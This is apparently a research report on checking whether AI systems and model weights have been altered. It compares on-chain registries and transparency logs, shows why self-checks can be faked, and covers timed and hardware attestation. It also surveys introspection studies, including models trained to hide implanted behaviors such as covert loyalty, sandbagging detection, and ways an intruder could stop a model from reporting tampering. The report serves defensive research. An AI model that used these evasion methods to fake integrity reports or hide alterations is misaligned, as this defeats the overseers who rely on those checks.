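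Replacing long-term keys with accounts moves the risk to the accounts. Someone who takes over a developer's account can sign an altered model, and it will pass verification. The signature will appear in the log, but this helps only if the developer monitors it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on a tool that alerts developers when a new signature appears under their name. Someone also needs to check that nobody has removed or rewritten log entries, and Purdue University runs a monitor that does this, according to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*.

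Protection against equivocation was less complete. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned log in October 2025 and promised to build in witnesses "soon". The new version also leaves timestamps to a separate service, so proving a date requires trusting that service. A later Sigstore post said the redesigned log was available in production but not yet the default for signing.

Logs of this kind already protect a lot of software. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, cites the Go Checksum Database, where Google records the name, version and hash of published modules for the Go programming language. It is essentially a registry of reference values, and it works without a blockchain.

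### ERC-8004, an on-chain registry for AI agents

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), the best-known on-chain design for AI agents, has a different purpose. It proposes identity, reputation and validation registries to help agents from different organizations decide whether to deal with each other.

In Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an identity is a transferable token that points to a registration file with the agent's name, description and contact addresses. The file format in a later version of the specification has no required field for a hash of the agent's code, so an agent can replace its model without changing anything in the registry. The owner can also sell the identity, along with the ratings from the agent's clients. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a review of the field, argues that an agent's identity should cover its operator, its model or software version and its permitted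 tasks, as well as a name and an account, which would be much closer to what an integrity check needs.

Equivocation can also return through the registration file. The specification allows the token to point to an ordinary web address, and whoever runs that site can change the file, or show different files to different readers, without changing anything on the blockchain. An owner can prevent this by putting the file in the token or on IPFS, a storage network that finds files by their hashes. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 27% of agents on the Base network used a web address and about 5% used IPFS, while 81% of agents on BNB Smart Chain had the file in the token.

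One study examined 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. The ratings were even less useful. The contract accepts almost any number as a rating and can return a simple average, so a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce the most-rated agent's average from 99.9, based on 1,552 ratings, to zero. Across the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of ratings came without evidence that the reviewer had used the agent.

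The validation registry is the part of ERC-8004 closest to an integrity check. An agent's owner asks a named validator to examine a piece of work, and the validator responds with a score from 0 to 100. The validator could base the score on repeating the work, on a cryptographic proof or on evidence from hardware. Since the owner chooses the validator, a perfect score means little to a reader who doesn't trust that validator. The official version of the registry is also not in service. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, reported in September that the standard was still a draft. The identity and reputation registries were running on more than 20 networks, but the developers had withdrawn the validation registry to rework it with specialists in trusted execution environments.

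The registries may also be changeable. *ERC-8004 Upgradeable Implementation*, the documentation for one version of the contracts, explains that only the owner can authorize an upgrade, and recommends requiring several signatures or a delay in real use.

### The case for and against

Hinds and Torres-Arias, in *sigstore, blockchain vs transparency logs*, explain why Sigstore's designers chose a log over a blockchain. Blockchain users have to pay fees and keep a private key safe, which is a burden for unpaid volunteers. Anyone who gained a majority of the network's computing power or currency could attack it. Many applications reach the blockchain through a few companies' servers, so the system is less decentralized than it appears. They also point out that Ethereum's developers changed the blockchain's rules in response to a theft, the DAO hack. A public ledger is therefore hard to rewrite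 unless its community agrees to do so.

Some of these objections are weaker for an AI company. Xiong and colleagues measured a median cost of $0.055 to record a rating on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base. Storing a hash should cost roughly as much, though fees vary and a contract with several signatures costs more. At those prices, an entry every hour for a year would cost about $480 on Ethereum or $24 on Base. A developer with many hashes can put them in a Merkle tree and record only the root. A company that trains large models can afford this, and can presumably protect a few signing keys.

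A blockchain also doesn't depend on one operator to stay available. Sigstore plans to replace its log periodically and retire the old logs, so users have to keep their own copies of the proofs. And other smart contracts can act on a hash in an on-chain registry, for example by blocking payment to an agent whose version is no longer approved.

A log with independent witnesses would provide nearly the same evidence as a blockchain, with simpler tools, for a developer that only wants to publish a hash with each release. A blockchain is more useful when outsiders don't trust the developer to follow its own release rules, because a contract can make the developer wait two days or obtain an outside signature. That advantage disappears if the developer keeps a key that can replace the contract.

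## Why is a program a poor witness to its own integrity?

A self-check depends on a measurement, a reference value and a report. A blockchain can protect the reference value, but the program being checked still makes the measurement and sends the report, so anyone who can alter the program can falsify both.

### The circularity

Suppose a developer adds this check to an AI system:

```
measured = SHA-256(files on this machine)
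approved = value read from the on-chain registry
result   = (measured == approved)
send result to the verifier
```

All four lines are part of the program, so anyone who can alter the program can alter them too. If the third line becomes `result = true`, the system reports a match no matter which files it holds. The value on the blockchain is still correct, but it no longer affects the result. Someone who controls the machine can trivially defeat a single built-in check, as van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster point out in *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance* (2005).

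The argument has three premises:

1. A report that the program is intact is good evidence only if the part that produces the report is intact.
2. That part belongs to the program, so someone with enough access to alter the program can alter that part as well.
3. The verifier sees only the report, and an altered program can send the same report as an intact one.

A reported match is therefore almost no evidence that a server is unaltered when the adversary has that much access. Suppose the verifier believes that someone has altered one server in a hundred. If that person always controls the checker too, every server reports a match, so a match leaves the chance of alteration at one in a hundred. If the person controls the checker only half the time, a match lowers the chance to about one in 200. If the suspected cause is instead a failing disk, which is very unlikely to change the checker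 so that it still reports a match, a match lowers the chance almost to zero.

An altered system can still pass the check if the verifier makes the comparison. In this design, the system sends its measurement instead of the word "match", and the verifier looks up the reference value independently. But the reference value is public, so an altered system can look it up too and send it as its own measurement.

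If the verifier sends a nonce and the system has to return SHA-256(nonce, files), the system can't just repeat the published hash, and computing the response requires the original files. However, an operator who has altered a system usually still has the originals. To check the response, the verifier would also need the original files or a stock of answers prepared in advance, and a company that keeps its weights secret is unlikely to hand over the files.

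Signing the report doesn't help if the adversary can read the signing key. The locally stored key in the 2026 tool from *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* guards against accidents but not against a hostile program running as the same user. An organization's own signing key would give stronger protection, but the tool does not support one yet. The tool's audit log has a similar limit. Each line carries a hash of its own content, computed without a secret, so anyone who can edit a line can also compute a matching hash.

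The tool also relies on the coding agent to declare which files it changed for each requirement, which the paper calls "an honor-system component". A separate check compares these declarations with the changes found by Git, a version-control program, and warns about any file the agent left out. The warning comes only after the edit, but it doesn't depend on the agent's honesty.

A second program could check the first, but then something has to check the second. *Turtles All The Way Down*, by McCune, Perrig and colleagues, introduces this problem with the old joke about a woman who believes that the world rests on a turtle, which stands on another turtle, and so on forever. Asking an AI model whether someone has altered it doesn't solve the problem, because if someone has, the altered weights produce the answer. The chain of checks ends only at a component that the adversary can't alter, which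 most designs place in hardware.

Voting machines had this problem long before anyone proposed on-chain registries for AI. Manufacturers in the United States could submit hashes of their code to the National Software Reference Library, a public collection of reference values. Gardner, Garera and Rubin write in *On the Difficulty of Validating Voting Machine Software with Software* that there was no process for checking the machines against those hashes. Even with one, they write, officials would need "complete trust in the hash verification function", which is itself software that somebody may have altered. Storing the hashes on a blockchain would make them harder to tamper with, but officials would still have to trust that function.

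### The code that is read and the code that runs

A self-check can fail even if a developer hides it so well that nobody can find and remove it. Van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster showed that self-hashing can be defeated with the checking code intact, because it depends on an unstated assumption.

A processor takes bytes from memory for two purposes. It reads some as data, for example when a program computes a hash, and it fetches others as instructions to carry out. Let D(x) be the bytes a program gets when it reads memory address x, and let I(x) be the bytes the processor executes from the same address. The hash covers D(x), while the program's behavior depends on I(x). Self-hashing therefore assumes that

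D(x) = I(x) for every address x in the code.

A program that hashes its own code to check for tampering assumes that the code it reads is the code the processor runs. This is normally true, but van Oorschot and colleagues found that an adversary who controls the operating system can make the two differ, because the operating system manages the processor's memory hardware. The program then correctly hashes an unaltered copy of its code while the processor runs different code.

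The researchers tested the attack on a Sun workstation running a modified version of Linux, against a program that hashed its own code. They changed what the program did without triggering its check, and the overhead was under 0.1%, which a user would be unlikely to notice. The adversary doesn't need to find or understand the checking code, and one tool can work against every self-hashing program on that type of machine. The researchers built two versions of the attack, one incomplete, and argued that most general-purpose processors had the features it needs. The test hardware is more than 20 years old, but the operating system on an ordinary server still controls how programs access memory.

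A company that runs an AI system on its own servers has this level of control from the start, whereas an intruder who has broken into a single application usually doesn't.

A model's weights are data, so the corresponding assumption is that the checker hashes the same bytes the AI chips use in their calculations. This assumption is easier to break. Someone who controls the serving program doesn't also need to control the operating system, because the serving program chooses which file to load.

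### Time of check and time of use

Even an accurate measurement can go out of date. If someone alters the code or the weights after they are measured but before they are used, the measurement no longer describes the software the machine is running. Security researchers call this a "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU) problem.

Frequent checks shorten the gap between one check and the next, but a brief alteration can still fit inside it. Suppose a system checks itself at a random moment in every hour, and an intruder runs an altered version for three minutes. If the checker reports accurately, the check has a 3/60, or 5%, chance of falling within those three minutes. If the intruder does this in 20 different hours, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the system always checks on the hour, an intruder who knows the schedule can avoid every check.

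The check can also take more than a minute for a large model's weights. During that time, someone could alter a part of the file that the checker has already read, and the hash would still match.

Gardner, Garera and Rubin kept the gap between measuring and loading software small in a prototype voting machine by taking the measurement at the last step before the operating system started. Only one program was running then, so no other could change the disk in between. They had to assume that nobody had added hardware that could write to the disk directly. This approach suits a machine that restarts before each election better than an AI server, which may answer requests for weeks after loading its weights.

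Hardware support doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (2022) presents an attack of this kind on DICE, which uses small additions to a microcontroller's hardware to help fingerprint its software at startup.

### Overlapping checks and self-modifying code

One proposed fix is to include so many checks that an adversary can't remove them all. Van Oorschot and colleagues describe a design by Horne and colleagues that scatters short routines called testers through a program. Each tester computes a checksum of one section of the code. A checksum is a fast fingerprint that need not be as hard to forge as a cryptographic hash. The sections overlap, so the testers also check one another, and a large program may contain hundreds of them. The program can use the checksums in its ordinary calculations, so a wrong one causes a puzzling failure much later instead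 of an immediate alarm that would reveal the tester's location.

An adversary who edits the code has to disable almost every tester at the same time, which makes tampering much more work for someone who has only the finished program. But every tester reads the code as data, so all of them depend on D(x) = I(x), the assumption that reading address x as data returns the same bytes the processor would execute from it. An adversary who breaks that assumption can alter the program without disabling the testers. The testers also cover only the parts of a program that stay constant while it runs. And they don't stop the developer, whose own tools insert them and can insert a new set into an altered version.

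Giffin, Christodorescu and Kruger (2005) proposed using self-modifying code to test the assumption that the code a program reads is the code that runs. The program writes a new instruction into its own code and runs it. On a normal machine, the new instruction takes effect. If an adversary has separated the code that is read from the code that runs, the write changes only one copy, and the result shows that the copies differ. In their experiments on three processor families, the test added less than a millionth of a second to each checksum.

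They acknowledged that the method can fail against special hardware or an emulator, which is software that imitates a processor one instruction at a time. An emulator can keep the two copies consistent whenever the program tests them. It usually also makes the program much slower, but it can control the program's clock too, so an outside party would have to time the program to detect the slowdown.

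Van Oorschot and colleagues also mention checking intermediate results of the program's calculations instead of its code. Such checks appear to be immune to their attack because they don't read the code, but they are usually hard to add to existing programs or slow them down considerably.

### Timing the answer

In software-based attestation, an outside verifier measures how long a machine takes to answer. The machine needs no secret key or special hardware. SWATT, an early scheme for small embedded devices, has the device compute a checksum over its memory, reading addresses in an unpredictable order that depends on a nonce. An altered device has to do extra work to make each read return the original value, so its answer should arrive late.

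In 2005, Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, in *Pioneer*, applied the idea to a PC processor, an Intel Pentium 4 Xeon. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce and starts a clock.
2. A small checking program on the target machine computes a checksum over its own code, using the nonce.
3. The verifier stops the clock when the checksum arrives, and rejects the answer if it is wrong or late.
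4. If the answer passes, the checking program hashes a larger program, again using the nonce, and sends the result.
5. The checking program starts the larger program.

This is a serious attempt to escape the circularity, because the verifier uses the hardware's limited speed as evidence without having to trust the checking program. Only that small program needs to be timed, since it can then measure much larger files in the ordinary way. It also turns off interrupts, the signals that make a processor switch to other work, so that other software can't take over between the measurement and the start of the larger program.

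Seshadri and colleagues used Pioneer to build a detector for rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence by altering the operating system. The detector found every publicly known rootkit for the Linux version they tested.

The method depends on strict assumptions, and an AI data center would violate most of them:

| What Pioneer assumes | The situation on an AI server |
|---|---|
| The verifier knows the exact processor model, clock speed and memory delay | The operator supplies this information and could misstate it |
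| The machine has one processor, which runs one stream of instructions at a time | Servers typically have many processor cores working at once |
| No faster machine can help compute the answer | The server sits among thousands of other machines |
| Nobody has changed the hardware or the software inside attached devices | The operator owns the hardware, and the AI chips are attached devices |
| No faster way to compute the checksum exists | Nobody has proved this, even for the original processor |

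Seshadri and colleagues acknowledged that an adversary with a faster version of the checksum code could use the time saved to forge the answer. They chose simple instructions that are hard to speed up, but said that proving their version was the fastest possible remained an open problem.

To rule out help from another machine, Pioneer suggests connecting the verifier to the target with a cable or configuring the local network so that the target can reach only the verifier. A verifier that connects over the internet can do neither. In the original version of Pioneer, a forged answer took only about 0.6 milliseconds longer than an honest one, and ordinary internet delays can vary by more than that.

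Gardner, Garera and Rubin tried to make the difference large enough for a poll worker to notice. In their design, the worker would scratch the coating off a card to reveal a random challenge and the expected response, type the challenge into the voting machine and time the answer. They increased the number of rounds in the checksum from 2.5 million to 8.3 billion, so that the best known attack would take about three seconds longer than the honest version. But the honest version then took about 31 minutes, so the worker would have to detect a difference of roughly 0.16%, and repeat the procedure on every machine before every election.

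Gardner and colleagues concluded that using a timed checksum to verify a machine's software was impractical and likely to become more so. Newer processors carry out more instructions in parallel, which makes it harder to ensure that the checksum code leaves no spare capacity for an attacker to use. Their prototype's timed checksum covered a startup program of only about 100 KB, yet it still left out some startup code that could run after the check, because they couldn't examine that code fully and some of its values changed over time.

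### How secure are timed checks?

Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) found serious weaknesses in software-based attestation even on embedded devices, which should be the easiest case because they are slow, simple and often identical. They presented two general attacks, along with specific attacks on SWATT and on schemes built on a related technique called ICE, and demonstrated all of them on commercially available sensors.

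Both general attacks exploit assumptions about where malicious software can be. Some schemes fill a device's empty memory so that an attacker has no room for both the altered code and the original copy needed to pass the check. Ordinary code can be compressed, however, so the first attack makes room by compressing the original. The second uses return-oriented programming, in which an attacker links fragments of the device's legitimate code to make it do something new. A check for foreign code can miss this because the attack doesn't need any. Castelluccia and colleagues argued that these weaknesses would be difficult to fix.

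Armknecht, Sadeghi and colleagues (2013) formalized software-based attestation as a general scheme that covered most earlier designs, and derived conditions under which it would be provably secure. Roughly, an adversary must be unable to compute the checksum much faster than the honest code, predict which parts of memory the verifier will ask about, or store the original memory contents in much less space. The device must also get no outside help. These conditions are sufficient but may not all be necessary, so a scheme that fails one may still be secure, but its designers would need another argument to show it.

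The framework clarifies what a designer has to establish, but establishing it for a modern server would be very difficult. The designer would need a reliable lower limit on the time any possible program takes to compute the answer on that hardware. The limit would also have to hold for every configuration the operator might use, including undisclosed hardware.

Some researchers turned to hardware for this reason. In 2012, El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2009 critique, wrote that earlier software-based techniques "lack concrete security guarantees". Others have continued to develop timed checks for older equipment that lacks security hardware. Surminski's dissertation presents RealSWATT, the first software-based scheme for embedded devices that must meet strict deadlines. Timed checks are more promising on a small device than in an AI data center, because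 the device's owner often knows exactly what hardware it has and can control what it connects to.

### What self-checking can catch

The case against self-checking depends on an adversary who can alter the checker or control the machine it runs on. A self-check can still catch accidents that involve no such adversary, such as an outdated settings file, and it takes little computing time.

These mistakes are probably common in AI agents. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* examined 6,145 agent configuration files from 10,008 public code repositories. After adjusting for duplicate repositories, it found that about 10% of the file paths it tracked were exact duplicates across independent projects. A correction to one copy of an instruction file may never reach the others. A hash comparison at installation would show which copies differ from the approved version. The tool blocked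 the violations that its developer deliberately introduced in tests, but there is no evidence yet about how much it helps programmers in practice.

Self-checking also works against intruders with limited access. If someone steals a password that lets them replace a company's stored weights but not change the serving program, the program will measure the replaced weights and report a mismatch. Despite their results, Van Oorschot and colleagues considered hashes useful against outside attackers and some malicious software. Their examples were Windows Update, which uses signed hashes to check the programs it downloads, and Tripwire, which regularly checks files on a disk.

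How much a check can catch depends on which permissions the suspected intruder has:

| Who or what causes the change | Can they also alter the checker? | Is a self-check likely to detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| A disk error or incomplete copy | Almost never | Yes |
| An intruder with access only to the stored weights | No | Yes, when the system next measures them |
| Malicious software running as the same user as the checker | Usually | Only if it ignores the check |
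| An intruder who controls the operating system | Yes | Only if they make a mistake |
| The company that runs the system | Yes | Only if the company wants it to |

A cheap way for a developer to make tampering harder to hide is to separate the checker from the software it checks. If the checker runs under another user account, an intruder in the AI application has to break into that account too. If a second machine reads the files and computes the hashes, the intruder has to alter that machine or control what the first one sends it. Neither arrangement protects against a company that controls both machines, but both can help a company find out whether someone else has altered its system.

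A reported mismatch is more informative than a reported match. An adversary who wants to keep an altered system running has a strong reason to fake a match, but would rarely fake a mismatch except to force a shutdown. A reported mismatch is therefore worth investigating even when there is little reason to trust the checker.

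## Can a language model notice that it has been altered?

A language model is distinct from its host program, the inference code that runs it, though people often treat the two as one thing. The host program can hash the model's weights like any other file. To answer a user, it turns their text into numbers, combines those with the weights in one layer after another, and converts the result into the next word of the answer. The weights shape every step, but no step gives the model a list of them, so a model that states its own hash can't have computed it from its weights. As with a program's file, developers can't put the correct hash into the model without changing that hash.

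A model can read weights as data only if someone supplies them as input. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a test in which frontier models were given the weights of small language models as plain text and asked to find a poisoned one without running any code. In all 10 runs, a frontier model called Astra flagged a model poisoned during its original training. It flagged a model poisoned by later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) in seven. The frontier models could often tell which model was suspicious, but not what it did. The 140 GB of weights in the earlier example, printed as text, would be far too long for any current model to read.

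In practice, a model would get its hash from a tool. The host program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input as text, which may be false.

### Two copies, one answer

Suppose someone takes a copy of a released model and fine-tunes it to say "my hash matches" whenever anyone asks about its integrity. The two copies now have different hashes. Without a tool, the altered copy will still claim a match, and the original might do the same if its system prompt describes it as a verified release. Adding a tool helps in only one of the cases below, which assume that a model repeats what the tool reports unless someone has trained it not to:

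| Weights | Tool's report | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Match (true) | "My hash matches" |
| Altered, but still repeats the tool's report | Mismatch (true) | "My hash doesn't match" |
| Altered, but still repeats the tool's report | Match (false) | "My hash matches" |
| Fine-tuned to claim a match | Mismatch (true) | "My hash matches" |

Only the case in the second row produces a warning, and in that case the verifier could have read the tool's report directly. Sending the hash through the model adds no information and creates another way for the answer to be wrong.

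Researchers already train models to hide changes in this way. For AuditBench, a set of 56 test models, they gave each model a concerning behavior, such as covert loyalty to a country, and then trained it not to admit the behavior. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) questioned two of these models directly, and neither ever admitted its implanted behavior.

### Noticing changes during a run

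A model might still notice an alteration without knowing its own hash. Most of the evidence concerns activations, the intermediate numbers that the host program computes to produce each word. In activation steering, researchers add a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one layer. This can push the model toward a concept such as "bread" without changing the weights. A host program that did this secretly could produce altered answers while the weights file still matched its published hash.

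In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested nine Claude models, up to Opus 4.1. He told each model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to report an injection and identify the concept before mentioning it in any other way. Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

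Later experiments varied the prompt, the training and the kind of change:

- Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, gave a Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.
- *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) covers experiments on several open models. In one, researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, on the theory that training models to refuse also teaches them to deny having internal states.
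- Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, disturbed the activations for one sentence with meaningless random changes, then asked whether anything had happened.
- Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models to report steering and tested them on 121 new concepts.

| Experiment | Model and condition | Changes detected | False alarms |
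|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1, best setting | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen-32B, ordinary prompt | 0.3% | Not stated |
| | Same model, with the document | 39.9% | 0.6 percentage points higher |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, as released | 10.8% | 0% |
| | Same model, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Fornasiere and colleagues | Eight open models, strongest noise tested | At least 95.9% for most | At most 12.6% |
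| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | Qwen 2.5 32B, after training | 95.5% | 0% |
| | Llama 3 8B, after training | 43.3% | 0% |

These results are good evidence that some models can report some changes to their activations. But the detection rate depends heavily on the prompt and the training, so a verifier couldn't assume that the rate measured on one version would hold for the next. In the *Mechanisms* experiments, models that had received only their initial training could not tell injections from ordinary trials. The ability appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. After training on the same kind of pairs with the preferences reversed, one model reported injections more often when there were none.

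It is also unclear what the models detect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition that left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both detected real injections, often reported an injection here too. When given "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be registering that something is odd. An alarm based on a general sense of oddness could still be useful, but any user with a strange request could set it off.

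Even when a model can locate a change, an outside tool may do it better. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time, while a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, was right 99.1% of the time. When they made the change at a different layer, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

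Training a model to detect steering also has drawbacks. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that their trained detectors missed nearly all vectors pointing in unfamiliar directions, even when the vectors were just as large. Detection also didn't help the models resist steering. Steering Gemma 2 9B toward a chosen wrong answer worked 14% of the time before the training and 40% afterward. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1% before.

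The host program can also alter the model's words. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while 19 open models were writing their answers. The models' next words became less predictable to them on average, so the change affected their calculations. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies mentioned an out-of-place word. Fewer than 0.1% mentioned a substitution. The other replies that commented on the odd word tended to blame a typo or the user, or to describe it as a joke. Cetoli didn't ask the models to look for tampering, and a direct question might have produced more reports.

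One of Lindsey's experiments suggests that someone with access to a model's activations could also keep it from reporting tampering. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident when asked. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that reply, the model tended to accept the word as intentional.

### Describing changes made by training

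Steering does not change the weights, so the model keeps whatever ability it had to report changes. Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the report, and the altered model has no copy of its earlier self for comparison. It may still be able to describe its current behavior.

*Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behavior predicted it better than other models trained on the same data, and adjusted their predictions when researchers changed that behavior. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuned models could describe behaviors that their training had shown only through examples. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that even a very small adapter, an add-on set of trained weights, is enough to produce this effect.

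A model's description of itself can go out of date. In experiments described in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to predict one of their own tendencies, but the fine-tuning also changed that tendency. The tuned Llama model's predictions partly reflected its behavior before the fine-tuning.

A verifier would be more interested in unintended side effects. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had published. They measured whether each model had become safer, riskier or neither in 13 categories of harmful request, then asked the models the same question. The models answered correctly 13% to 32% of the time, depending on the test, compared with 33% for random guessing.

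Yoshida and colleagues did better with an introspection adapter, an add-on trained to make a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. On Qwen versions that the adapter had not seen in training, it correctly identified the direction of the change 73% of the time. This is only a modest improvement over always giving the most common answer, which would have scored 65%, and over a probe, which scored 66%.

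Shenoy and colleagues had introduced these adapters with Llama 3.3 70B and the Qwen3 models. They gave an adapter to an AI investigator examining the AuditBench models, which had learned to conceal their behaviors. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model, and at least one was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next-best tool. So training a model to deny a change doesn't necessarily erase information about that change from its weights.

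False alarms are the main problem. Shenoy and colleagues report that the adapter tends to invent behaviors from its own training, especially when attached to the unaltered model, where a tamper check should report nothing. In a test for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on evaluations, the adapter produced reports of it in 33% of responses from two models that did it and 16% from similar models that didn't. The adapter is also external to the model, so an auditor has to attach it and be sure that nobody has altered it.

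### Should a verifier count the model's answer?

The best reason to consider a model's reports is that the model may detect changes that a hash of its weights misses, such as steering during a run. It might also detect random faults in a chip's calculations, since Fornasiere and colleagues found that models readily detected random noise. Asking the model takes little effort, and an intruder who hasn't thought about its reports may leave them intact. If a model that normally reports nothing unusual starts reporting injected thoughts on one server, the operator should inspect that server.

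A verifier learns very little when a model reports no tampering. Suppose someone is steering the model on one server in a hundred, and the model detects this 20% of the time with no false alarms. If it reports nothing, the chance that its server is affected falls only from 1% to about 0.8%. Warnings could be unreliable too. Even if a model raises no false alarms in 100 trials, its true false-alarm rate could be about 3%, and at that rate roughly 15 of every 16 warnings would be false.

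These figures also apply only if the intruder leaves the model's ability to report changes alone. An intruder who can fine-tune the weights can train the model to deny any change, and one who controls the host program can delete a warning before the user sees it. Newer models may detect changes more often than Opus 4.1 or the open models in these experiments, but better introspection would not solve either problem.

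An operator worried about intruders could test the model's reporting ability by injecting known concepts from time to time. If the model normally detects 20 of 100 injections and now detects five, something has probably changed. But the test requires control of the host program, and an operator with that control can hash the weights instead, which takes less work and is far more precise. A verifier who doesn't trust the operator still needs a measurement made outside the operator's control.

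## Can hardware measure the code on the system's behalf?

In remote attestation, the hardware measures the software and signs the result, and the software only passes this evidence along. Altered software can withhold the evidence but can't change it without invalidating the signature. This removes the circularity of software checking itself, but the verifier has to trust the chipmaker and, as two attacks in autumn 2025 showed, anyone who can open the machine.

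### From power-on to a signed quote

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores measurements in registers the rest of the machine can't freely overwrite. At startup, beginning with the root of trust, each program sends the TPM a hash of the next program before starting it.

Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only ask the TPM to extend the register, which replaces the old value with a hash of the old value joined to the new measurement:

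new = H(old || measurement)

If the register starts at zero and three programs load in turn, with measurements m1, m2 and m3, it changes like this:

```
R1 = H(0  || m1)     firmware measures the boot loader, then starts it
R2 = H(R1 || m2)     boot loader measures the kernel, then starts it
R3 = H(R2 || m3)     kernel measures the serving program, then starts it
```

Each program's hash is recorded in the register before the program runs, so the program can't falsify it. If someone alters the kernel but leaves the boot loader intact, the boot loader records the altered kernel's hash, and the register holds a different value, R2′. Once running, the altered kernel can send the TPM any measurements, but to bring the register back to R3 it would need to find an x for which H(R2′ || x) = R3, which amounts to finding a second preimage.

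A register holds only one hash, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. The verifier recomputes the chain from the log and confirms that it ends at the value in the register. The full exchange has six steps:

1. The verifier sends a nonce.
2. The hardware signs the register values together with the nonce. The result is a quote.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates that link the signing key to the manufacturer.
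4. It confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. It compares the measurements with the reference values, which could come from an on-chain registry.
6. It checks whether the chip's own firmware has the latest security fixes. For Intel chips, the best possible result is "UpToDate".

A valid quote shows that an intact machine exists, but the verifier may be connected to a different one. The measured software can link the quote to the connection by creating a key pair when it starts and putting a hash of the public key in the quote. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes a 64-byte field in Intel's quotes that the measured software fills in, with room for a 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte hash. Tinfoil's client software compares the server's encryption key with the key in the evidence before sending any data. An impostor could forward another machine's quote but couldn't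 complete the connection without that machine's private key.

### TPMs, trusted execution environments and GPUs

A TPM records how a machine started but doesn't shield the running software from the machine's owner. A trusted execution environment (TEE) does both. The main versions for servers, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a real one. Normally the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, can read and change everything inside them. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and blocks the hypervisor's access to it. An older Intel technology, SGX, protects a smaller region called an enclave.

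| Component | What its evidence covers | Does it protect a running AI system from the owner's software? |
|---|---|---|
| TPM | The machine's firmware, boot loader and operating system | No |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine's initial contents, and later code if the software records it | Yes |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine's initial contents | Yes |
| NVIDIA GPU in confidential computing mode | The GPU and its mode | Yes, for data in the GPU's memory |

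Intel's signatures depend on a chain of keys. Rezabek and colleagues explain that an Intel enclave on the machine creates the key that signs quotes. A second Intel enclave certifies that key using the processor's own key, which has a certificate from Intel. Anyone who obtained the processor's key could therefore certify signing keys of their own.

The measurement also has to cover everything that can act as code. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites research by Takekoshi and colleagues on configuration tables that a host machine passes to a virtual machine at startup. These tables can contain instructions that the virtual machine's kernel executes, but the startup measurement left them out, so a malicious host could use them to insert code without changing the measurement.

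AI models run mostly on GPUs, so a TEE that covers only the main processor leaves the weights exposed once they move to a GPU. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU's memory. On Tinfoil's servers, the startup software inside the virtual machine checks each GPU's attestation and aborts if one fails. Because the processor has already measured that software, a client that verifies the processor's quote can conclude that the GPU check took place, without examining the GPU evidence.

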